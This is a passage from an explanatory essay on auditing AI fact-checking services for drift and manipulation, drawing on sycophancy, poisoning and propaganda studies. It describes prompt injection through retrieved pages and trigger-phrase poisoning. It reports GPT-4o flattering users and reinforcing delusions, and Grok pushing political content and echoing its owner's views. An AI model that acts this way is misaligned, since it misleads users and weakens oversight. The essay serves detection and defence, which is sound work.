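| Share of runs rating the claim false | Pages saved in March | Pages found in May |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 85% |
| New version | 40% | 45% |

Here the version affects the ratings far more than the pages do, which points to drift. If both versions had rated the claim false in 90% of runs with the March pages and 40% with the May pages, the change in pages would explain the difference. Someone would then have to check whether the payment had changed or the search had found an outdated page.

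Saving the pages doesn't hold constant what a model memorised in training, and a newer model's training data may include the June 2025 increase. The comparison works best with claims that were settled long before either model's training ended. Users of a closed chatbot can't control its search step, but they can paste the same documents into the question each time. This tests how the service weighs evidence, but not how it finds that evidence.

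### Behaviour that changes under the same name

An auditor can compare versions only if they know there has been an update. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) ran the same questions twice a day and found at least three shifts that coincided with identifiable events. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its judgements changed on exactly those days. Mistral's answers changed in the middle of the month, when its chat interface changed. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5. The models were judging political questions, which is close to what a verification service does.

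*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, reports a larger reversal. In August 2025, the model that OpenAI's API offered as "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. A different team produced the August results, so differences in method might explain some of the change. However, GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same between the two tests, which makes that explanation less likely. Developers can at least tell from the word "latest" that the model behind the name can change.

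*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate a probability, and some APIs reveal these probabilities. The method is to send the letter "x", request one token, and check whether the average probabilities have changed by more than their usual fluctuation. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

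Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) for more than four months. They detected nine likely changes at the hosting company Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 at Chutes, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. The alarm does not distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or show whether any verdict changed, so it works best as a signal to run a fuller test. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities this method needs.

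### What to record with each verdict

With each verdict, an operator should store the date, the exact model version, the full instructions, copies of the pages the search returned, and settings such as how long the model reasons before answering. An operator that wants to keep the instructions secret can publish a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing any character changes the hash, so outsiders can see that the instructions were edited. This matters because altered instructions reached Grok's users on X three times in 2025.

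A record of the model alone would not have shown what changed in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in spring 2026. Users complained for six weeks that it had got worse, but the model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning setting on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March, and on 16 April added an instruction to be less wordy. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had performed only slightly worse on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

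Each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic says that the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation at first, and that neither its own use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. Even with full access to its own system, the company took weeks to find the causes.

Outsiders usually have far less information. When Full Fact tested false claims earlier in 2026, it accessed ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs without specifying a model, and it could not tell which versions people were using in the apps. In NewsGuard's yearly audits, Perplexity repeated none of the false claims in 2024 and 46% in August 2025, and Euronews (2025) notes that the audit did not explain the decline. Version records could have shown whether the decline began with a new model, a new search tool or different instructions.

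### The regression set

A regression set is a fixed list of claims with settled answers. The operator tests the service on these claims before and after every update. The set should cover the topics and languages people ask about, with extra claims where errors would do the most harm.

Each round also needs some fresh claims, perhaps 200 that were settled recently, because answers leak and engineers tune services to familiar tests. Both versions should judge these claims from the same saved evidence. If the new version scores higher than the previous one on the old list but lower on the fresh claims, the improvement probably comes from leaked answers or tuning.

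Before anyone sees an update's test results, the operator should decide which results would block its release. For example, the operator might block any update that lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point, or that gets any of 50 critical claims about medicines and emergencies wrong in most runs. If managers choose the threshold afterwards, they can find a reason to release an update that is already late.

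Old versions have to stay available too. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay from 2023, pointed out that OpenAI kept its dated snapshots for only a few months. An operator that rents its model can negotiate longer access or use a model whose weights it can download. It should also save the old answers, because a model's behavior can change even when its name doesn't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) checked 40 supposedly frozen models and found that only eight kept a stable answer length. A shorter answer may contain the same verdict, but it suggests that the provider changed how it ran the model.

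### The paired test

Suppose a service gets 940 of 1,000 settled claims right. After an update, 50 right verdicts become wrong and 20 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls from 94% to 91%.

The other 930 claims don't help to decide which version is better, because both versions were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the 70 changed claims would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In 70 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard error (its typical size by chance) of √70, or about 8.4. The actual difference is 30:

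(50 − 20) / √70 ≈ 3.6 standard errors.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand updates. This paired comparison is called McNemar's test. An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated 94% and 91% as results from separate samples would find a difference of only 2.6 standard errors, which chance produces about once in a hundred updates.

Like the margin of error for a sample, this calculation assumes that the claims are independent, so the auditor should count ten versions of one rumour as a single claim. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true here, the 3.6 would fall to between 1.4 and 2.2, and the case against the update would be much weaker.

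Kaplan's method also includes a null test, in which the auditor compares two runs of the same version. Any difference between them is noise, so a comparison that regularly reports drift in this test is faulty. When a test finds no change, Kaplan wants the auditor to report how large a change it could have missed. If the update had turned 35 correct verdicts wrong and 35 wrong verdicts right, the 95% margin would be 1.96 × √70 / 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points either way. A rule that blocks a loss of one point would need a set of about 2,700 claims to reduce the margin to one point.

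An AI judge's mistakes matter less in this test than in a test of accuracy. The auditor must use the same judge for both versions, so that any mistakes it makes with both largely cancel out. The test would still miss a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

A steady overall score can hide drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained models on harmful medical advice and found that the overall score across seven traits did not change, although two of the traits had clearly shifted. Chen and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% may have gone from right to wrong, while 4.0% went from wrong to right. The auditor should therefore repeat the paired test for each important topic, using a stricter threshold because more tests produce more false alarms. The auditor should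 also check whether the changed verdicts favour one side.

The reasoning setting can hide drift as well. When one of Kaplan's models reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the medical advice in its training was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Both of Kaplan's models were small and deliberately damaged, so the effect may be larger or smaller in commercial services. But an operator that shortens the reasoning to save money, or to reduce delays as Anthropic did, should treat the change as an update and run the whole set again.

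### Slow change and the running chart

Some drift is too gradual to detect by comparing each version only with the previous one. Suppose each update turns 12 right verdicts wrong and 8 wrong ones right on a 1,000-item test. The net loss of four verdicts is only 0.9 standard errors, so every update passes, but after ten updates the service's accuracy has fallen by four percentage points. Also comparing the newest version with the oldest one available would reveal the decline.

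A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does the same job week by week. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. The auditor adds up how far each result exceeds a chosen allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − a)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in week t, a is the allowance and S is the running total. Suppose the auditor checks 500 live verdicts a week and expects 30 errors, or 6%. To catch a rise to 7%, or 35 errors, the auditor sets the allowance halfway between the two, at 32.5, and raises an alarm when the total passes 25.

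| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 33 | 36 | 31 | 37 | 35 | 38 | 34 | 39 | 36 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 15 | 16.5 | 23 | 26.5 |

None of these weeks looks alarming by itself, because a normal week can have up to about 40 errors by chance. The total passes the alarm level in week nine. With these settings, a real rise to 7% would take about ten weeks to detect on average, and a false alarm would occur only once in several years. A lower alarm level would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

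The chart shows that errors have increased, but not why. An election or a war can bring harder questions, which will increase errors even if the way the service judges claims hasn't changed. When the alarm sounds, the auditor should go back to the regression set and the saved evidence.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is a public attempt at this kind of monitoring. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact asked leading AI models (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) the same questions. Staff scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

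Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. Full Fact found that models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

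Twenty-two questions are far too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in general. Repeating them daily is valuable because ten weeks would give about 70 answers per question from each model. Scattered wrong answers suggest randomness, but if a model is right until one Tuesday and wrong every day afterwards, the model or its sources have probably changed. Two days of answers, such as a wrong one on Sunday and a right one on Monday, are too few to distinguish randomness from a change. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, which will make slow changes easier to see.

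### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Chen and colleagues drew wide attention to drift in 2023 by reporting two declines in GPT-4's performance between March and June. Its accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that the model had become less capable.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the programming test had counted a change of format as a decline. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, retested the code and found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%. They still reasonably considered the format change a problem, because they had asked for code only and software built on the old format would have broken.

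The essay also pointed out that every number in the original maths test was prime. In its own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and the essay described the models as equally bad. Chen and colleagues' revised test, in which half the numbers are composite, still shows the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The results probably differ because the essay's composites excluded numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise.

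The June version called nearly every number composite. This drift is serious for a verification service even if the model is no less capable than before, and it would look like an improvement on a regression set made up only of false claims.

Chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, almost double the 18% of a year earlier, according to NewsGuard (2025). But beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that they declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and had stopped declining by 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise in false claims to updates that made chatbots answer more prompts and search the web. Among the questions they did answer, the failure rate rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, which is far less than double. A regression test should therefore count abstentions separately from errors.

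### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. The company edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

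The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

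User approval is a particularly poor test for a verification service, since people like to hear that they were right. A swap test that varies what the user appears to believe would reveal more. OpenAI's users noticed the flattery within days, but users are much less likely to notice that a verification service has become slightly too willing to confirm health rumours.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including unreliability and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle changes, which it had not done in April. These promises were sensible, but they concerned an internal process, so outsiders still need their own tests to know whether the next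 update has caused drift.

### When the reference answers drift too

All of these comparisons need fixed reference answers, but those answers may change too. People who read a service's verdicts repeat them in posts and articles, which can become training data for the next model and sources for the next regression set. The service and its test can then drift together, much as Wikipedia and the newspapers confirmed each other's mistakes.

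Suppose a service is wrong on 8% of claims, and the people who update the reference answers unknowingly adopt a quarter of its mistakes. The measured error rate falls to 6%, although the service's verdicts are the same as before. A second service trained on the same text would also agree with the altered answers. How far this has gone is unclear, but Kaplan notes that developers increasingly train models on the models' own filtered output.

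Human judges' standards can also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards rise as models improve, so the same answer earns a lower rating than it once did. An auditor can check for this by mixing saved answers from earlier years into each new batch, without telling the judges which are old. If the judges now rate the old answers differently, their standards have changed.

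The reference answers need similar protection. The auditor should store each one with its date and the original evidence, such as a court record or a table of election results, and any later change should require new evidence of the same kind. Some answers should predate widespread use of the service, and people working without AI should periodically re-examine a sample. Reference answers about recent claims are harder to protect because many available sources may already repeat the service's verdict.

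## Guarding against manipulation by outsiders, owners and governments

Unlike drift, manipulation is always deliberate, and its methods depend on who is behind it. Outsiders can influence the service only through the material it reads, whereas owners can edit the service itself. Governments can do both, by filling the web with propaganda and passing laws that bind the operator.

### How false material reaches a verdict

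An outsider can manipulate the service most quickly through its search step, because a false page can affect verdicts as soon as a search engine indexes it. The effect ends when the operator blocks the page.

Manipulating a service through its training data is slower. Developers train language models on text copied from much of the web, and a model can memorise a false claim that appears there often enough, but months may pass before that model reaches users. The damage is also harder to undo, because the operator cannot simply delete a document from a finished model and may have to retrain it.

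A page can also contain instructions written for the model, such as a line directing any AI system to treat the page as authoritative. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one text, and cannot always distinguish an instruction from a quotation. Operators can label retrieved text as evidence, strip out text that human readers would not see, and use one model to extract the facts and another to judge the claim. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. An auditor can also repeat the query with one page removed at a time, and someone should read any obscure page whose removal reverses the verdict.

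### The dispute over the Pravda network

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard believes the network writes more for AI systems than for people. As evidence of intent, it quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

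The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied that October with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School (HKS) Misinformation Review. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of those. Across all four chatbots, 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support a falsehood.

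Alyukov and colleagues attribute these citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. If only Pravda has written about a topic, a chatbot that searches for it will find Pravda. Three of their questions were about well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, and none of the answers to those cited Pravda. Five questions from NewsGuard produced 14 of the citations, and five written to match very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, produced the other 20.

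They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The first two criticisms are fair. The third is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts debunked answers separately, but outsiders can't settle it without seeing the answers.

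The HKS study has its own weaknesses. It used only thirteen questions, and repeating them doesn't make up for the small number. The researchers also asked them all on 22 April 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, so the chatbot companies had time to deal with the sites NewsGuard named.

The two explanations are also less opposed than the argument suggests. Alyukov and colleagues reason that deliberate manipulation should produce Pravda citations on all kinds of topics, but a sensible propagandist would choose topics that nobody else covers, or invent a story so that no other coverage exists. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially. Their study is better evidence on how often an ordinary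 user would see the result. This is probably rare, because the user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot then has to rely on what it finds.

Neither study shows that the network has changed what models learn in training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page most likely found it by searching.

Citations alone are a poor measure of harm, because an answer may cite an outlet to contradict it. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, which found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts. That is far above the 8% in the HKS study, but "state-aligned" covers many more outlets than the single network in that study.

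### The NPR and NewsGuard test of July 2026

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard ran a broader test in mid-July 2026, which Huo reported in August. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In one of the latter, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions and debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time on average.

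The AI summaries above search results did worse, although they still debunked the falsehoods more often than not. Google's did so most of the time, while Bing's usually failed to debunk them. However, Bing showed a summary for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions, so its result is based on a small sample.

NPR also counted how often each tool left a falsehood completely unchallenged. Chatbots did this less often than ordinary search results, and AI summaries did it more often. The standard for search engines was lenient. They failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, though a reader might click on one of nine bad links and miss the good one. The standard for chatbots was lenient too. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned doubts only in the sixth paragraph, by which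 point many readers would have stopped.

Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat a quarter as the chatbots' general error rate, but it is less reassuring about manipulation, because the people who ask about a planted story are the ones it was meant to reach.

The results give some support to the data void explanation. Huo cites a working paper by Wack, which found that AI tools make more mistakes where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have caused the failures, or Claude may have cited them because there was little else to find.

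A service can flag a false claim in one language and repeat it in another. NPR asked its questions only in English, and when it asked about a petition in Taiwan for the president's resignation, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Copilot cited a site in a network of 13 fake news sites that French investigators identified.

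### What planted training data can and cannot do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the assumption that larger models are harder to corrupt. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

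A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough for the attack to work at every model size. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make an attack on a large model impractical.

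The study did not show that an attacker could change a verdict with 250 documents, though many people could write that many. The models learned to produce gibberish, which any user would notice, and only after a phrase that ordinary users would never type. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether planted web pages would get past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that defenders have some advantage, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents.

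In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that text posted by strangers on other people's websites can survive filtering and reach training data. They then planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this made up 0.1% of the training text, their largest model, before any further training, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After further training as an assistant, the difference was only 2.6 points. The largest model had just 1.3 billion parameters, but it is encouraging that the later training removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones.

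The other study found that a planted falsehood can be hard to detect. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. But in a game where a series of yes-or-no answers determined the choice of capital, the models' answers led to the false one in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds. Conversely, some models still preferred the true capital when asked directly, but chose the false one more often in the game than models trained on true statements did.

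Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts claiming that Australian police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, including accounts that left out the inflated number, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. An auditor who only asked how many people police had charged could get a correct answer and miss the misleading story. The posts made up 1.76% of the additional training text, far more than an outsider could expect to achieve, so the study is better evidence about how to test for planted claims than about how likely they are.

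On present evidence, operators should guard against attacks through search first. These attacks require fewer resources and work immediately, and researchers have seen them in commercial products.

### Counting origins instead of websites

Planted pages can fool a service that requires several sources before giving a firm verdict if it only counts websites. The Pravda network has about 150 domains, which such a service could treat as 150 separate sources. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, pass through so many outlets that they eventually appear in search results and no longer look like the work of one group.

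The service should count a claim's independent origins rather than the pages that repeat it. Suppose a search returns ten pages that support a claim. Six belong to one network, three are news sites that copied the network's story, and one is a local newspaper that sent its own reporter. The ten pages therefore have two origins. If the service requires two origins, an attacker has to deceive or imitate an independent reporter, which is harder than registering another domain.

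Many true stories start with one outlet, so a verification service that required two origins would have refused to confirm most investigative scoops on their first day. The service can reduce this harm by naming the outlet and saying that nobody else has confirmed the story, instead of calling it false.

Some operators may prefer a list of trusted sites. This blocks most planted pages, but it gives whoever keeps the list power over every verdict and excludes small outlets that may be the only ones covering a local event. Neither method helps if a shared search index hides the better pages. A more direct remedy is to fill gaps in reliable coverage. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users, and the chatbots that rely on search results, when a topic has little reliable coverage. They also suggest that search engines work with news organisations to cover such topics in advance.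 Full Fact's before-and-after test suggests that a single published fact-check can correct several services, although somebody has to notice the false story first.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

An employee can bias an AI system in its owner's favor without the owner asking for it. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

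On 14 May, Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions from X users, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI had given much the same explanation in February (The Decoder, 2025). The company did not name the person responsible.

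xAI already had a review process for such changes, but the person had got around it, according to the statement covered by Neowin. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

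On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and explained that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for about 16 hours. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison looked for this text in the history of instructions xAI had published since May and did not find it. He concluded that updating the public copy by hand was inadequate and urged xAI to publish each new version automatically.

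xAI has therefore kept only part of its promise. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that the company still regularly published instructions for several versions of Grok, including the one that replies on X. OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. But the public did not get to review every change, since the instructions blamed for the July posts were missing.

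Users discovered all three changes because Grok's behaviour was conspicuous or because somebody asked for the instructions. An instruction to judge claims by one of Musk's companies slightly more leniently might have gone unnoticed for months.

### Two-person approval and published instructions

Requiring a second person to approve every change would probably have prevented the February and May incidents, if xAI's account of them is accurate. The computer that installs the change has to enforce the rule, because in May the rule existed but one person could bypass it.

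The July incident would have been harder to prevent this way because, according to xAI, a software update restored old text by mistake. A reviewer who saw only the new code might well have approved it. Reviewers need to see the complete instructions the model will receive and its answers to a set of test questions.

Approval by two people doesn't protect the service from its owner. Both reviewers may work for the person who wants the change, or may agree with the change themselves, as like-minded administrators did on the Croatian Wikipedia. The service could require at least one reviewer to work for an independent body that the owner cannot dismiss. This would slow urgent corrections, so the operator might let one person restore an earlier approved version, but not install a new one.

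Publishing the AI's instructions with a dated history of changes guards more directly against manipulation by the owner, because journalists and rivals can read what the owner has ordered. But readers still have to trust that the published instructions are the ones in use. Automatically publishing each version before it takes effect would help, and so would a public log that reveals tampering.

The published text may also be incomplete. Anthropic publishes the instructions for Claude's website and apps, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they don't apply to the version software developers use. It also cites Willison's finding that Anthropic left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. For a verification service, a missing description of the search tool could matter more than the rest of the text.

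Even complete instructions would not show what the model learned in training, how the search tool ranks its results, or which sites the operator has blocked. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on subjects such as the war in Gaza, though nothing in its published instructions called for this. xAI explained that the model identified xAI as its maker and searched for the company's or Musk's views in order to match them. An owner could therefore hide a bias better by training it into the model than by writing it into the instructions.

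Publishing how a service works can also help attackers. xAI's instructions for Grok 4 told it to look for sources representing every party to a controversy. A propagandist who reads this learns that a fringe website may get into the answer by claiming to speak for one of the parties. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers publishing their training data and filters, but say that nobody has yet analysed how much this helps an attacker.

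Operators have little reason to keep their instructions secret, since users obtained Grok's in February just by asking. They have more reason to protect their lists of suspicious domains and the claims they use in tests, which lose their value once an attacker knows them. An operator could publish the instructions and show the rest only to auditors. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to send the regulator a report on each model that includes its system prompt. An official can then compare the instructions with the model's behaviour, but the public has to rely on the official.

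### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Owners also have to earn money, and the people who pay may care what the verdicts are. The best-documented example is the credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Few investors could examine the thousands of loans behind a mortgage bond, so they relied on the grade. American regulations also used grades from officially recognised agencies to limit what many banks and funds could hold, so investors who distrusted the agencies often had to use them anyway.

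For much of the twentieth century, the agencies sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied a period when Moody's already charged issuers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because both agencies had rated the same bonds, this is fairly strong evidence that who paid influenced the ratings.

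The conflict grew with the market for mortgage securities, bonds that pay out from bundles of home loans. A few large banks created most of them, and a bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another. Moody's revenue from these and similar products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of its total revenue that year, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

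The commission found that Moody's gave its highest grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private American companies had that grade in early 2010. Many of the mortgage grades soon proved wrong, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A Senate investigation found that the rating agencies eventually cut more than 90% of the triple-A subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk, the category for risky bonds.

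The downgrades alone don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and an honest analyst using those models would also have been wrong. The commission blamed both the models and the pressure from paying clients. The two causes are hard to separate, because an agency that expected to lose business by being stricter had little reason to look for faults in its model. Asking a second agency gave investors little protection, since it had the same clients and made similar assumptions about house prices.

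Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act. The act created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine every registered rating agency each year, and it required the agencies to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy. It also required regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. The SEC later tightened the separation between staff who sell ratings and staff who produce them. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in 2017.

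The reforms left the main conflict of interest in place, since issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Congress asked the SEC to study having an independent board choose the agency for each security, but the SEC published its study in 2012 and never created the board. Another provision would have made it easier to sue the agencies over ratings printed in official sales documents. The agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings, sales of some new securities stalled, and within days the SEC suspended the requirement to print them. The agencies could defeat this reform by withholding permission because the market depended so heavily on their ratings.

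### Separating the money from the verdict

An AI verification service may earn money from advertisers, business customers or governments whose claims it has to judge, even though it is unlikely to charge people for rating their claims. Its owner may also have other companies to protect. An operator can bar its sales staff from contacting the people who set the service's instructions, much as the SEC's rules do for credit rating agencies. This stops salespeople from asking for favours, but everyone in the company still knows which customers provide its revenue.

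A stronger separation would put the money into a common fund and let an independent board decide who checks what, as Congress proposed for credit ratings. Evidence from the 1970s suggests this would reduce bias towards paying clients. But nobody has tested it on the mortgage market, and the board would itself become a target for capture.

Charging the users would also remove the claimants' influence, but users have interests too. A fund doesn't want a rating agency to downgrade bonds it owns, and subscribers to a verification service may prefer one that confirms their politics. Many small funders are safer than one large one. Meta provided about a third of the revenue, on average, of the fact-checking organisations that depended on it, which left them exposed to a funding cut even though Meta didn't interfere with their verdicts. A government could pay for everything, but this would work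 only if readers trusted it not to interfere.

### How states use fact-checking and national AI models

Many governments give their citizens little reason to trust them. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how authoritarian states have adopted the language and methods of fact-checking. Russia's state-backed War on Fakes project endorses claims that fit the official account and dismisses others as manipulation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, another Russian project, Coronafake, asked the public to collect news reports that contradicted official accounts, including casualty figures.

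A state can mislead people even with accurate verdicts. Asmolov cites fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government who said that protest images had been altered with AI, then presented this as evidence that the protests themselves were staged. The images may well have been altered, so these fact-checkers could have scored well on a test of whether each verdict was right. An auditor would also have to look at which claims they chose to check and what they concluded from their verdicts.

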